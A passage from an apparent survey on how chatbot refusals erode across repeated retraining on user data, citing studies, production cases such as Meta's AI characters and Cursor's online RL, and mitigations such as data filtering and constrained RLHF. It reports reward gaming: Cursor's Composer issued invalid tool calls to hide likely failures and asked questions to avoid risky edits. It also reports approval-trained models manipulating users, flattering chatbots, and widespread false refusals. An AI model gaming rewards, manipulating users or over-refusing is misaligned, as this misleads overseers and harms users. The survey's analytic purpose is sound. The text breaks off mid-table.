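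Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that much of the apparent effect of safety training can come from choosing how a response opens. They forced pretrained models without safety training to begin their responses with a refusal, such as "I cannot", and the models usually continued refusing. They also compared safety-trained models with versions without safety training, token by token, and found that the probabilities differed most at the start of the response. Fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of those early tokens the most.

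This is consistent with the damage that harmless conversations do to safety training. Nearly every example in a set of helpful answers starts by answering, so training on them makes the model less likely to open with "I cannot." If the model has also learned little about how to stop once it starts to comply, it will go on to answer requests it would previously have refused.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, instead attribute the erosion to how similar refusals are to one another. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its responses began "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common five-word opening accounted for only about 1% of responses. The model seems to have learned to give a wide variety of requests one rare, fixed response that has little connection to what the user asked.

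Researchers trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for requests they had not seen in training. Learning a fixed refusal therefore looks much like memorising an arbitrary sentence. When trained on refusals written for each request, the models never converged on a single reply.

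Gradient sizes showed the same pattern. On identical requests, the fixed refusal produced a gradient of size 58.6 and the arbitrary sentence 54.4, compared with 7.3 for tailored responses, so tailored responses required much smaller changes to the model. A fixed refusal with an explanation fell in between, at 26.2, so adding a standard explanation doesn't remove the problem.

Zhang and colleagues then gave pretrained models safety training with different kinds of refusal and fine-tuned them further on harmless data. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful response at each stage.

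| Model | Refusals in safety training | After safety training | After further harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tailored | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Tailored | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Both models ended up safer with tailored refusals than with fixed ones, mostly because they started out safer. The tailored refusals did not clearly hold up better during fine-tuning. Qwen's share of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points with tailored refusals and 26 with fixed ones, while Mistral's rose by about 60 with either. A third experiment supports the theory more strongly, with a rise of 26 points for tailored refusals and 38 for fixed ones. These models had only brief safety training, so the figures probably overstate how fragile a commercial chatbot's safety training is.

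The two explanations overlap, since the opening words of a fixed refusal determine the rest. Both suggest that refusals should engage with the particular request. Chatbot Arena voters also preferred longer refusals, so users and safety teams may want the same kind of refusal.

A third explanation is that safety depends on a small number of directions in the model's weights, which updates for other tasks easily overwrite. *SafeTune* cites evidence for this, but also a study in which researchers could not cleanly separate the directions used for safety from those used for other abilities. If the two can't be separated, a company can't protect refusals simply by freezing part of the model.

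### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Imitation trains the model to adopt someone else's wording, even where it already had a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning on on-policy data only makes some of the model's existing responses more likely.

Suppose a model answers a type of question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in a plain style 39% of the time, and correctly in an elaborate style 1% of the time. If reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, the two correct styles grow in proportion, towards 97.5% and 2.5%. If the developer instead trains the model to imitate examples that all use the elaborate style, that style grows from 1% to nearly 100%. Both models end up answering correctly, but the KL divergence from the original model (the measure used in the KL penalty) is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.9 after reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 after imitation.

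Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this distance determines how much a model forgets. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and coding. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities than imitating examples did. The distance from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the forgetting well under both methods. In a small artificial task, they also built a set of examples that kept the distance as short as possible, and a model trained to imitate them forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

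Fine-tuning a model on its own best-liked answers should therefore keep it closer to the original than fine-tuning it on reviewers' rewrites or answers from another company's model. But *RL's Razor* tested general abilities, and fine-tuning may affect refusals differently from coding or general knowledge.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), Cho and colleagues measured safety directly, using five sets of adversarial requests. They found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. *Tulu 3* is less reassuring. Lambert and colleagues followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO on paired preferences and then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics.

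| Safety score after each stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 88.3 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the safety score by less than two points in either model. DPO lowered it by more than five, although its data included prompts from the safety datasets and responses from the model itself. Each stage used different data and started from the previous stage's result, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But the DPO result shows that a model can lose safety even when its training data includes on-policy responses.

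A reward for correct mathematics doesn't depend on whether the model refuses requests, but user approval does. Williams and colleagues trained models on their own responses, and the models became manipulative because users rated the harmful responses highly. Such on-policy training limits accidental damage to refusals, but it doesn't protect them from a reward that favours compliance.

### Methods that learn from real conversations

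Researchers have begun to combine these approaches on chat logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues trained models on WildChat conversations in two ways. In the first, a model uses a person's follow-up message to rewrite an answer that disappointed them, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. In the second, a reward model scores new answers using a profile it builds from the person's earlier conversations.

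Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following, and similar feedback improved reasoning. These results don't show whether the models still refused harmful requests. This is a serious gap because a follow-up message may be a complaint about a correct refusal, and the first method would train the model to satisfy it. The second method gives the model information about the individual user, the kind of information that allowed Williams and colleagues' models to target the people they could influence. Neither risk is certain to materialise, but a test of helpfulness would not detect either.

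Training on text from users doesn't always reduce safety. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used public web text, such as forum answers, rather than chat logs. For each text, a language model wrote a question that the text could answer. The policy then wrote several answers to the question, and a reward model scored them using the original text as a reference. DPO trained the policy to prefer the best answer over the worst.

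The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, became much better at general requests, and its score on SafetyBench stayed about the same. Training on a standard set of prompts, without the web text as a reference, lowered the score from 71.9 to 70.4. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 unsafe texts to the web data, the score was 71.5.

The policy wrote its own answers here, and the web text only helped to judge them, so the method avoids training the model to copy unfamiliar wording. There was also no user to dislike a refusal. However, SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the safe option but still agree to a harmful request in a chat. The result shows that learning from people's writing need not erode a model's knowledge of what is safe, but SafetyBench does not measure the violation rate.

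## What happens over many retraining cycles

Most fine-tuning experiments measure how much a single update weakens safety training. A deployed chatbot may be updated dozens of times, each time on conversations that an earlier version helped create. Small losses in safety can therefore recur from one update to the next, while the users and ratings that might reveal them also change.

### How a model shapes its successor's data

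People respond to what a chatbot has just written, so the model affects every conversation in its log. It also affects who appears in the log. If it lectures people who ask about drugs, they may take those questions elsewhere, and the next training set will then contain fewer such questions. Ratings probably shift as well, because users judge answers against what they expect from the model.

Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's AI characters, found that preference data goes out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 picked the preferred response in 61% of pairs from that month's interactive chats. On the October and November batches, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The team kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so changes in the conversations probably explain much of the drop.

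Habits can also pass from one version of a model to the next through logged conversations. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of the logged conversations it was continuing. A habit of complying with doubtful requests might spread in the same way, though the team did not test this.

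*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how these effects can confuse comparisons between models. In one example, 100 users ask each of two models to write a routine email. Both produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder next. The new model succeeds at 70% of hard requests and the old one at only 30%, yet the new model looks worse in an A/B test because it gets more hard requests. In the second round, it gets 80 hard requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model gets 10 hard and 80 routine. Over both rounds, the new model succeeds about 81% of the time and the old one about 87%.

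The same effect can hide a safety problem. Companies sometimes test a candidate model by replaying prompts that users sent to its predecessor, but Li points out that people using the new model may send more of the prompts that lead to safety incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 messages are harmful requests. The old model answers 5% of them, causing 5 incidents, and the candidate answers 6%, so the replay predicts 6 incidents. If users discover that the candidate is more willing to answer and send twice as many harmful requests, there will be 12.

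Li also gives a condition under which a replay and an A/B test must favour the same model. The difference between the models on the old prompts has to be at least the share of prompts that change type multiplied by the gap between the new model's best and worst success rates. In the second round of the email example, 78% of prompts change type and the gap is 20 percentage points, so the difference would have to be at least about 16 points. It is about 4 points, so the two tests can disagree, and in this round they do.

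Users can also be slow to notice an improvement. If an update fixes false refusals about medicines, people who gave up asking about medicines may not try again during a week-long test. Their ratings will then show no benefit.

### Small losses add up

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful test requests, and each retraining cycle removes 2% of the refusals that remain. After n cycles the refusal rate is 98% × 0.98ⁿ.

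| Cycle | Refusal rate | Drop since the previous version | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | – | 2.0% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 2.0 points | 4.0% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 1.8 points | 11.4% |
| 10 | 80.1% | 1.6 points | 19.9% |
| 15 | 72.4% | 1.5 points | 27.6% |

The increase from each retraining cycle is small enough that it would fall within the margin of error on a test of 500 prompts, but by the last cycle the model answers more than a quarter of harmful requests.

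A developer who rejected any candidate more than three points below the current model would release all 15 of these updates. A developer who measured the same limit from the original model's score would reject the second update, when the refusal rate reaches 94.1%. Comparing each candidate with the previous version is still useful because it can reveal sudden drops that a comparison with the original would not. If one update raised refusals to 99.5% and the next cut them to 96%, the model would be only two points below the original but 3.5 points below its predecessor.

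The KL penalty requires the same choice of reference. A reward advantage for complying multiplies the odds that the model complies. If each released model becomes the reference for the next cycle, these multipliers compound, so fifteen cycles with the same reward have the same effect as one cycle with a penalty 15 times weaker. An advantage of 0.25β, where β is the penalty's coefficient, would raise compliance from 2% to 2.6% in the first cycle and to about 46% by the fifteenth. If the original model remained the reference throughout, compliance under the best policy would stay at 2.6%.

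These examples assume that every cycle pushes in the same direction. Real updates can also restore refusals, as happened in some fine-tuning experiments when training continued. But losses over several rounds can also be much larger than 2%. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats the revision of deployed models as a continual-learning problem, in which each round may erode what earlier rounds established.

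In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two older models on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples in each round. Their safety score averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Over the three rounds, it fell from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama's drop is equivalent to losing 22% of its remaining score in each round. The training taught specialist subjects and did not use user ratings, so a chatbot's routine updates could do far less damage.

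Guo and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's after each round and triggers extra safety training if the rate has fallen by more than 5%. If the monitor compared each model with the previous one instead, the refusal rate could fall by more than half over 15 rounds without triggering extra training.

### BlenderBot and hostile users

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the resulting conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. About 30% of the conversations were adversarial or toxic.

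The BlenderBot team built a reward model from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, hired workers' labels and existing safety datasets. When they trained a small version of the chatbot on the reward model's scores, the share of responses scored as good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team suspected that safety was only a small part of what the reward model measured, and that it scored some unsafe responses as good.

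The team solved most of the problem by training the chatbot on explicit examples. It learned to deflect unsafe messages with a reply that mentioned the topic, and not to use such replies in harmless conversations. Safety in the hostile conversations rose above 99%, and the quality score stayed at 90.4%. With one stock reply and no examples of when to avoid it, quality had dropped to 39.7%, because the chatbot deflected harmless messages too.

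The team then trained the full 175-billion-parameter model for three rounds, discarding positive examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages. Inappropriate responses fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, so repeated training does not have to make a model behave worse. But the raters saw only responses to safe conversations. The team also deployed only the final model, so the experiment did not test how each new version would affect its users.

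### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues describe a commercial retraining loop in much more detail. They built 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and spring 2025.

Each cycle after the launch began with logged conversations. The team removed those that failed safety or privacy filters, removed some near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then chose the more engaging of two responses, rewrote poor ones, and marked false refusals. The team trained the main reward model on these choices. User traffic supplied prompts and the data for predicting reactions. Annotators also held their own conversations with the characters.

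Every version started again from Llama 3.1 70B, with safety examples in its training mixture. Unlike in the 2% example, damage to one version's weights therefore did not pass directly to the next. The logs, annotations and reward models did carry over, so a bias towards compliance could still return through them.

The team had a strong commercial reason to keep retraining on recent conversations. In one A/B test, it trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's conversations or older ones. The newer prompts increased the breadth of engagement, which measures how regularly people used the characters during the test week, by 1.6%. They increased its depth, which measures how much people interacted with the characters if they used them at all, by 10.6%.

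The table shows how each public version changed engagement compared with the model then in production. The win rate is the share of user prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's response to its predecessor's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate | False refusals on user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | – |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 30.7% |
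| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 28.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 26.5% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 19.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 14.9% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 20.4% |

The paper says that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but these figures from its appendix show that only six did. Breadth fell slightly with version 8, and depth fell with version 12. Several of the smaller changes, including both of version 8's, could be due to chance. The larger gains are clear, although some came from new features, such as image generation, which contributed to versions 9 and 10.

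After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The paper says that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. A high win rate alone was therefore a poor warning sign. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, better distinguished version 12 from version 14. It preferred version 14 to its predecessor 57.3% of the time, but version 12 to its predecessor only 43.7% of the time.

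### Ranking responses and optimising for them

Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs only to rank candidate responses, not as a reward for reinforcement learning, because version 12 had failed and users' ratings had biases, such as the thumbs-up for a farewell.

Ranking limits the harm from a bad score because it can only choose among responses a model has already written. Reinforcement learning instead keeps shifting the model towards whatever scores well, including responses the reward model overrates. But the effect of ranking can also compound if the model that writes the next candidates is trained on each round's winners, as in the worst case for Meta's Love-reaction prompts.

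Another production system, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot Ash, provides evidence for the distinction. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including gaining an insight, complaining and returning after several days, and combined 26 of the predictions into one score.

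In simulated conversations, a score based on user agreement alone produced more than 90% of the gain in predicted retention that the combined score did. Scores that rewarded agreement or appreciation also led users to write shorter messages. Users then showed fewer signs of distress, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that looked only at retention and distress could mistake a flattering chatbot for a helpful one.

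When the team used the combined score to choose between responses and trained a model on those choices, significantly more real users returned in an A/B test. However, simulated users disengaged more often after this training, even though the score penalised disengagement. When the team used the same score as the reward for reinforcement learning, the average response in simulations grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. They conclude that a reward that is safe for selecting responses is not always safe to optimise.

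### What Meta's refusal figures leave out

False refusals by Meta's characters became much rarer, but the paper gives conflicting figures. The main text reports a fall from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic. The appendix reports a fall from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then a rise to 20.4% in version 15. The paper does not explain the difference, which may be due to different prompts.

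Neither set shows that the characters still refused harmful requests, and the paper gives no violation rate for such requests. It reports that "instruction violations" fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but these are cases where a character broke its creator's instructions. Refusing to discuss an acceptable topic counted as a violation. The team also tracked how often the model cooperated and how often it avoided a preachy tone. A model can improve on all of these measures by refusing less, and answering a harmful request need not worsen any of them.

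Meta also used automatic filters to block unsafe prompts and responses in live conversations, and it required each new model to pass automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. These checks may have worked well, but the paper does not give the pass mark, so the violation rate could have risen from version to version and still met it. The filters could also hide erosion in the model itself, because users never see the blocked responses.

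### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Meta released the models for its characters about a month apart. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates some models several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

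0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does better to stay silent whenever p is below 25%.

The training method needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer.

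User feedback taught Cursor's model to hold back suggestions more often, which was possible because Cursor scored silence higher than an unwanted suggestion. A chatbot trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has no similar scoring rule to protect its refusals.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, 15 cycles take just over three days. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

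Composer also found two ways to game its reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

The other problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some of those questions were useful, but without a correction the editing rate would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

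Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt becomes a "bug report" that helps the team improve the training.

This is a good argument about failures that users can see and the reward records. Composer's broken calls weren't penalized because Cursor discarded the evidence, and staff found the avoided edits through monitoring. The argument also assumes that satisfying the user is the right goal. A programmer may keep code with a security flaw because it seems to work, and someone who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain.

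Before each release, Cursor runs the candidate through "eval suites, including CursorBench", its own benchmark, to check for significant regressions. The post doesn't mention any tests of refusals or other safety behaviour. Cursor may run some, but five hours leaves little time for people to probe each version by hand. The post also describes the risk as a new version being worse than the previous one. If Cursor compares candidates only with their predecessors, it could miss gradual losses.

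### Other production systems in 2026

Online services in China have reported similar training. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a shopping platform. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning from users' clicks consistently raised the click-through rate. A model that suggests searches has few occasions to refuse, so the result provides little evidence about refusals, but it shows that daily updates can work commercially on a large consumer service.

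*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a test of AI search on RedNote, a social media app, with 10% of live traffic in each group. Engagement rose, and the rate of bad cases stayed very low. Reporting both is better than reporting engagement alone, but if the bad-case rate combines harmful answers with irrelevant ones, an improvement in relevance could hide an increase in harm.

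Some companies now offer this kind of training as a service. Ronak Malde's company Trajectory collects records of how clients' AI agents perform and uses them to improve the agents, according to AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), an article based on a talk by Malde. Trajectory's early customers include Harvey, Decagon and Rogo. Malde calls the current process "pseudo-continual learning" because data arrives continuously but the models still train in offline batches.

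Malde also said that on long tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls, training became unstable at around 120 billion parameters, and models began to depart from the formatting they had learned during instruction tuning. Trajectory developed remedies, and Malde said a model of that size then outperformed one trained with standard reinforcement learning on long office tasks. Refusals are also learned after pretraining, so the same instability could affect them, but Malde gave no results for refusals.

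## Protecting refusals during retraining

A developer training a model on user data can protect refusals by removing risky examples, adding safety examples, setting a limit on harm that no amount of user approval can override, or restricting how far parts of the model may change. Researchers have mostly tested these methods against accidental damage, where harmless data weakens refusals. User approval is a harder problem because it can reward the model for complying with requests it should refuse.

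### Removing the riskiest examples

A model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data can often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this distinction in the activations of fine-tuned models (the numbers their layers compute while processing text). The models had become more compliant in general, so the team built a filter to find the training examples most responsible for that change.

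The filter starts from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. It subtracts the model's average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers, which gives a direction that represents compliance. It then scores each training example by how much further the example's response lies in that direction than the model's own response would. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor.

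The team drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows violation rates, which the paper calls attack success rates, on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Original model | After training on everything | After removing the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
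| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering prevented between 29% and 86% of the increase. The smaller training set doesn't explain this, because another filter that also removed a fifth of Alpaca lowered Llama 3.1's rate by only 3.5 points. But every filtered model was less safe than the original, and the three trained on Dolly still answered about half of the harmful requests.

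The paper reports no scores for usefulness, and removing the riskiest examples could reduce it considerably. The riskiest Dolly examples had longer responses and came more often from brainstorming and open questions, while the safest were mostly tasks like classification and extracting facts from a passage. A chatbot company that deleted the riskiest fifth of its logs might lose many of the conversations it most wanted to learn from.

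An ordinary content screen is a poor substitute, as Reddy and colleagues also found with their smallest models. One of the riskiest examples was a wistful reflection on parenting. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Meta's Llama Guard classifier rated safest, Llama 3's violation rate rose to 66.8%, compared with 37% for 1,000 random examples and 2% for the 1,000 that DataShield rated safest.

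Classifiers also miss plainly harmful conversations of an unfamiliar kind. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on conversations in which a chatbot agrees with abuse, expresses a prejudice, or fails to notice that someone is in distress. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 37% of the conversations about distress, and Google's Perspective API caught 20%.

The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset in which 10% of the conversations were of these three kinds. When given similar conversations to continue, the model produced toxic replies 59.6% of the time, compared with 13.1% after training on clean data. Filtering the dataset with OpenAI's tool before training lowered the rate only to 53.0%, and filtering it with the best classifier they tried lowered the rate to 44.1%.

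Replacing the flagged replies worked much better than deleting the conversations. Cheruvu and colleagues replaced each one with a safe reply, fine-tuned the model on the edited conversations, and then used DPO to make the safe reply more probable relative to the toxic one. Even when OpenAI's tool did the flagging, the toxic rate fell to between 7% and 10%, so the model must have generalised from the examples the tool caught to those it missed. Training took twice as long, and the model became slightly worse at predicting real replies. This method prevents a model from learning toxic replies, but the team did not try to preserve the refusals it already had.

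Better classifiers would not prevent every failure. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Mixing in safety examples

Safety examples push the weights back towards refusing while the user data pushes them in other directions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training mixture with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

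The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. In *DataRx* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows Llama-3-8B's average violation rate across the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

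| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random examples | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the violation rate, an increase the team attributes to noisy data. The increase was much smaller when the examples were all refusals of harmful requests, so a developer should check what a "safety" dataset contains before adding it.

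DataRx improves on this by selecting the harmful requests where the model's own response differs most from the refusal in the dataset. Requests that the model already reliably refuses add little. Accuracy on the seven tasks generally changed by no more than about two points. However, the method was not enough for Mistral-7B, which had weak safety training. Its violation rate was still 30% with the best examples from Aegis and 62% with the best from BeaverTails.

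Adding more safety data usually increases false refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that each further batch of safety examples brought a smaller gain in safety, while false refusals rose noticeably. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After training on refusals of political requests, Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. A test that measured only unsafe responses would have missed this rise in false refusals.

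The proportions of the training mixture matter as well as its size. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose training mixture gained many refusals but no general data, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 11%. False refusals nearly doubled, although the test for them had only 34 prompts.

Training on harmless prompts that look dangerous can reduce false refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on difficult harmful requests also refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data cut this to between 30% and 51%, but the success rate of real jailbreaks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also settled on equal numbers after trying several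 ratios, with 1,200 examples of each kind. Corrected false refusals from user complaints could supply the harmless examples, provided someone checks that each request was harmless.

### Refusals that last longer

The wording of refusals in safety examples affects how well they survive later training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on fixed refusals and another on refusals tailored to each request. They then fine-tuned both on 7,473 school math problems, with no safety examples.

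| Refusals in safety training | Harmful requests refused before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60.6% | 16.2% |
| Tailored | 67.7% | 34.2% |

After the mathematics training, the model with tailored refusals kept about half of them, while the model with fixed refusals kept about a quarter. Before that training, the two had refused harmless XSTest prompts about equally often (9.6% and 9.2%, respectively), so the tailored version wasn't simply more cautious.

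Good tailored refusals take some work to produce. Zhang and colleagues had a safety-trained model write them, but 94% of its responses began with a standard refusal, so they had to weaken its safety training before it would explain what was wrong with each request. The explanations may also carry a small risk. Immediately after safety training, 5.2% of the responses to harmful requests from the model trained on tailored refusals contained quite specific harmful detail, compared with 4.0% for the model trained on fixed refusals. The tailored model did better by a looser standard.

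The advantage was much smaller when the team used DPO for the safety training. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs chosen to favour natural and helpful safe responses. Both answered almost no harmful requests at first, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca they answered 75% and 71% respectively. A near-perfect safety score before retraining is therefore weak evidence of how long the refusals will last, and developers still need to include safety examples in every round even if the safe responses are better worded.

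### A limit on harm

When user approval is a reward, changing the data leaves a conflict unresolved. In a weighted sum of approval and safety, enough approval always outweighs the safety penalty. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats safety as a limit instead. It uses a reward model and a separate cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Training then tries to

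maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The usual KL penalty still applies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out how Safe RLHF solves this problem, using a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = average of [reward − λ × (cost − d)]

The nonnegative multiplier λ sets how heavily L penalizes harm. Training alternates between updating the policy π to increase L and adjusting λ, raising it if the average cost is above d and lowering it if the cost is below d.

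With a limit on harmful compliance, the objective is still a weighted sum of approval and safety, but the safety weight, λ, is adjusted during training. Suppose the approval reward is higher by 2β for complying with a harmful request than for refusing, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Training subtracts λ from the reward when the model complies and nothing when it refuses, and the limit is the original model's compliance rate of 2%. Setting λ to 2β cancels the advantage of complying and keeps compliance at 2%. If the developer then makes the approval reward 2.5 times as strong, the advantage becomes 5β. Compliance would rise to about 29% if λ stayed fixed at 2β, but the limit makes training raise λ to 5β, which returns compliance to 2%.

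Like a safety reward, the limit works only if the model behind it detects the harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the method is also expensive, because the developer has to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy.

### When safe answers offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness of limiting average harm, called "safety compensation". In Safe RLHF, a response counts as safe if its cost, a score for harm, is zero or less. Very safe responses can have costs far below zero, so they can offset unsafe responses and keep the average within the limit.

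| Request | Response | Cost | Cost, with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | Gives the recipe | −9 | 0 |
| How to treat a burn | Gives careful advice | −3 | 0 |
| How to poison a neighbour | Gives instructions | +9 | 9 |
| Average | | −1 | 3 |

The average cost is −1, so the policy satisfies the limit even though it explains how to poison someone. Nothing in training then requires that answer to be fixed, and λ may even fall. The problem could be worse on real traffic, where harmless messages far outnumber harmful requests. If 99 harmless answers each had a cost of −1, they could offset 11 harmful answers that each had a cost of 9.

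Peng, Guo and colleagues set negative costs to zero, as in the last column, so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The average can then reach zero only if every response is safe. Their method, RePO, trains the model for helpfulness alone on safe responses and penalises unsafe ones. The penalty's weight grows as long as any unsafe responses remain, up to a fixed maximum.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The table shows the share of responses that each judge considered safe.

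| Model | Judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
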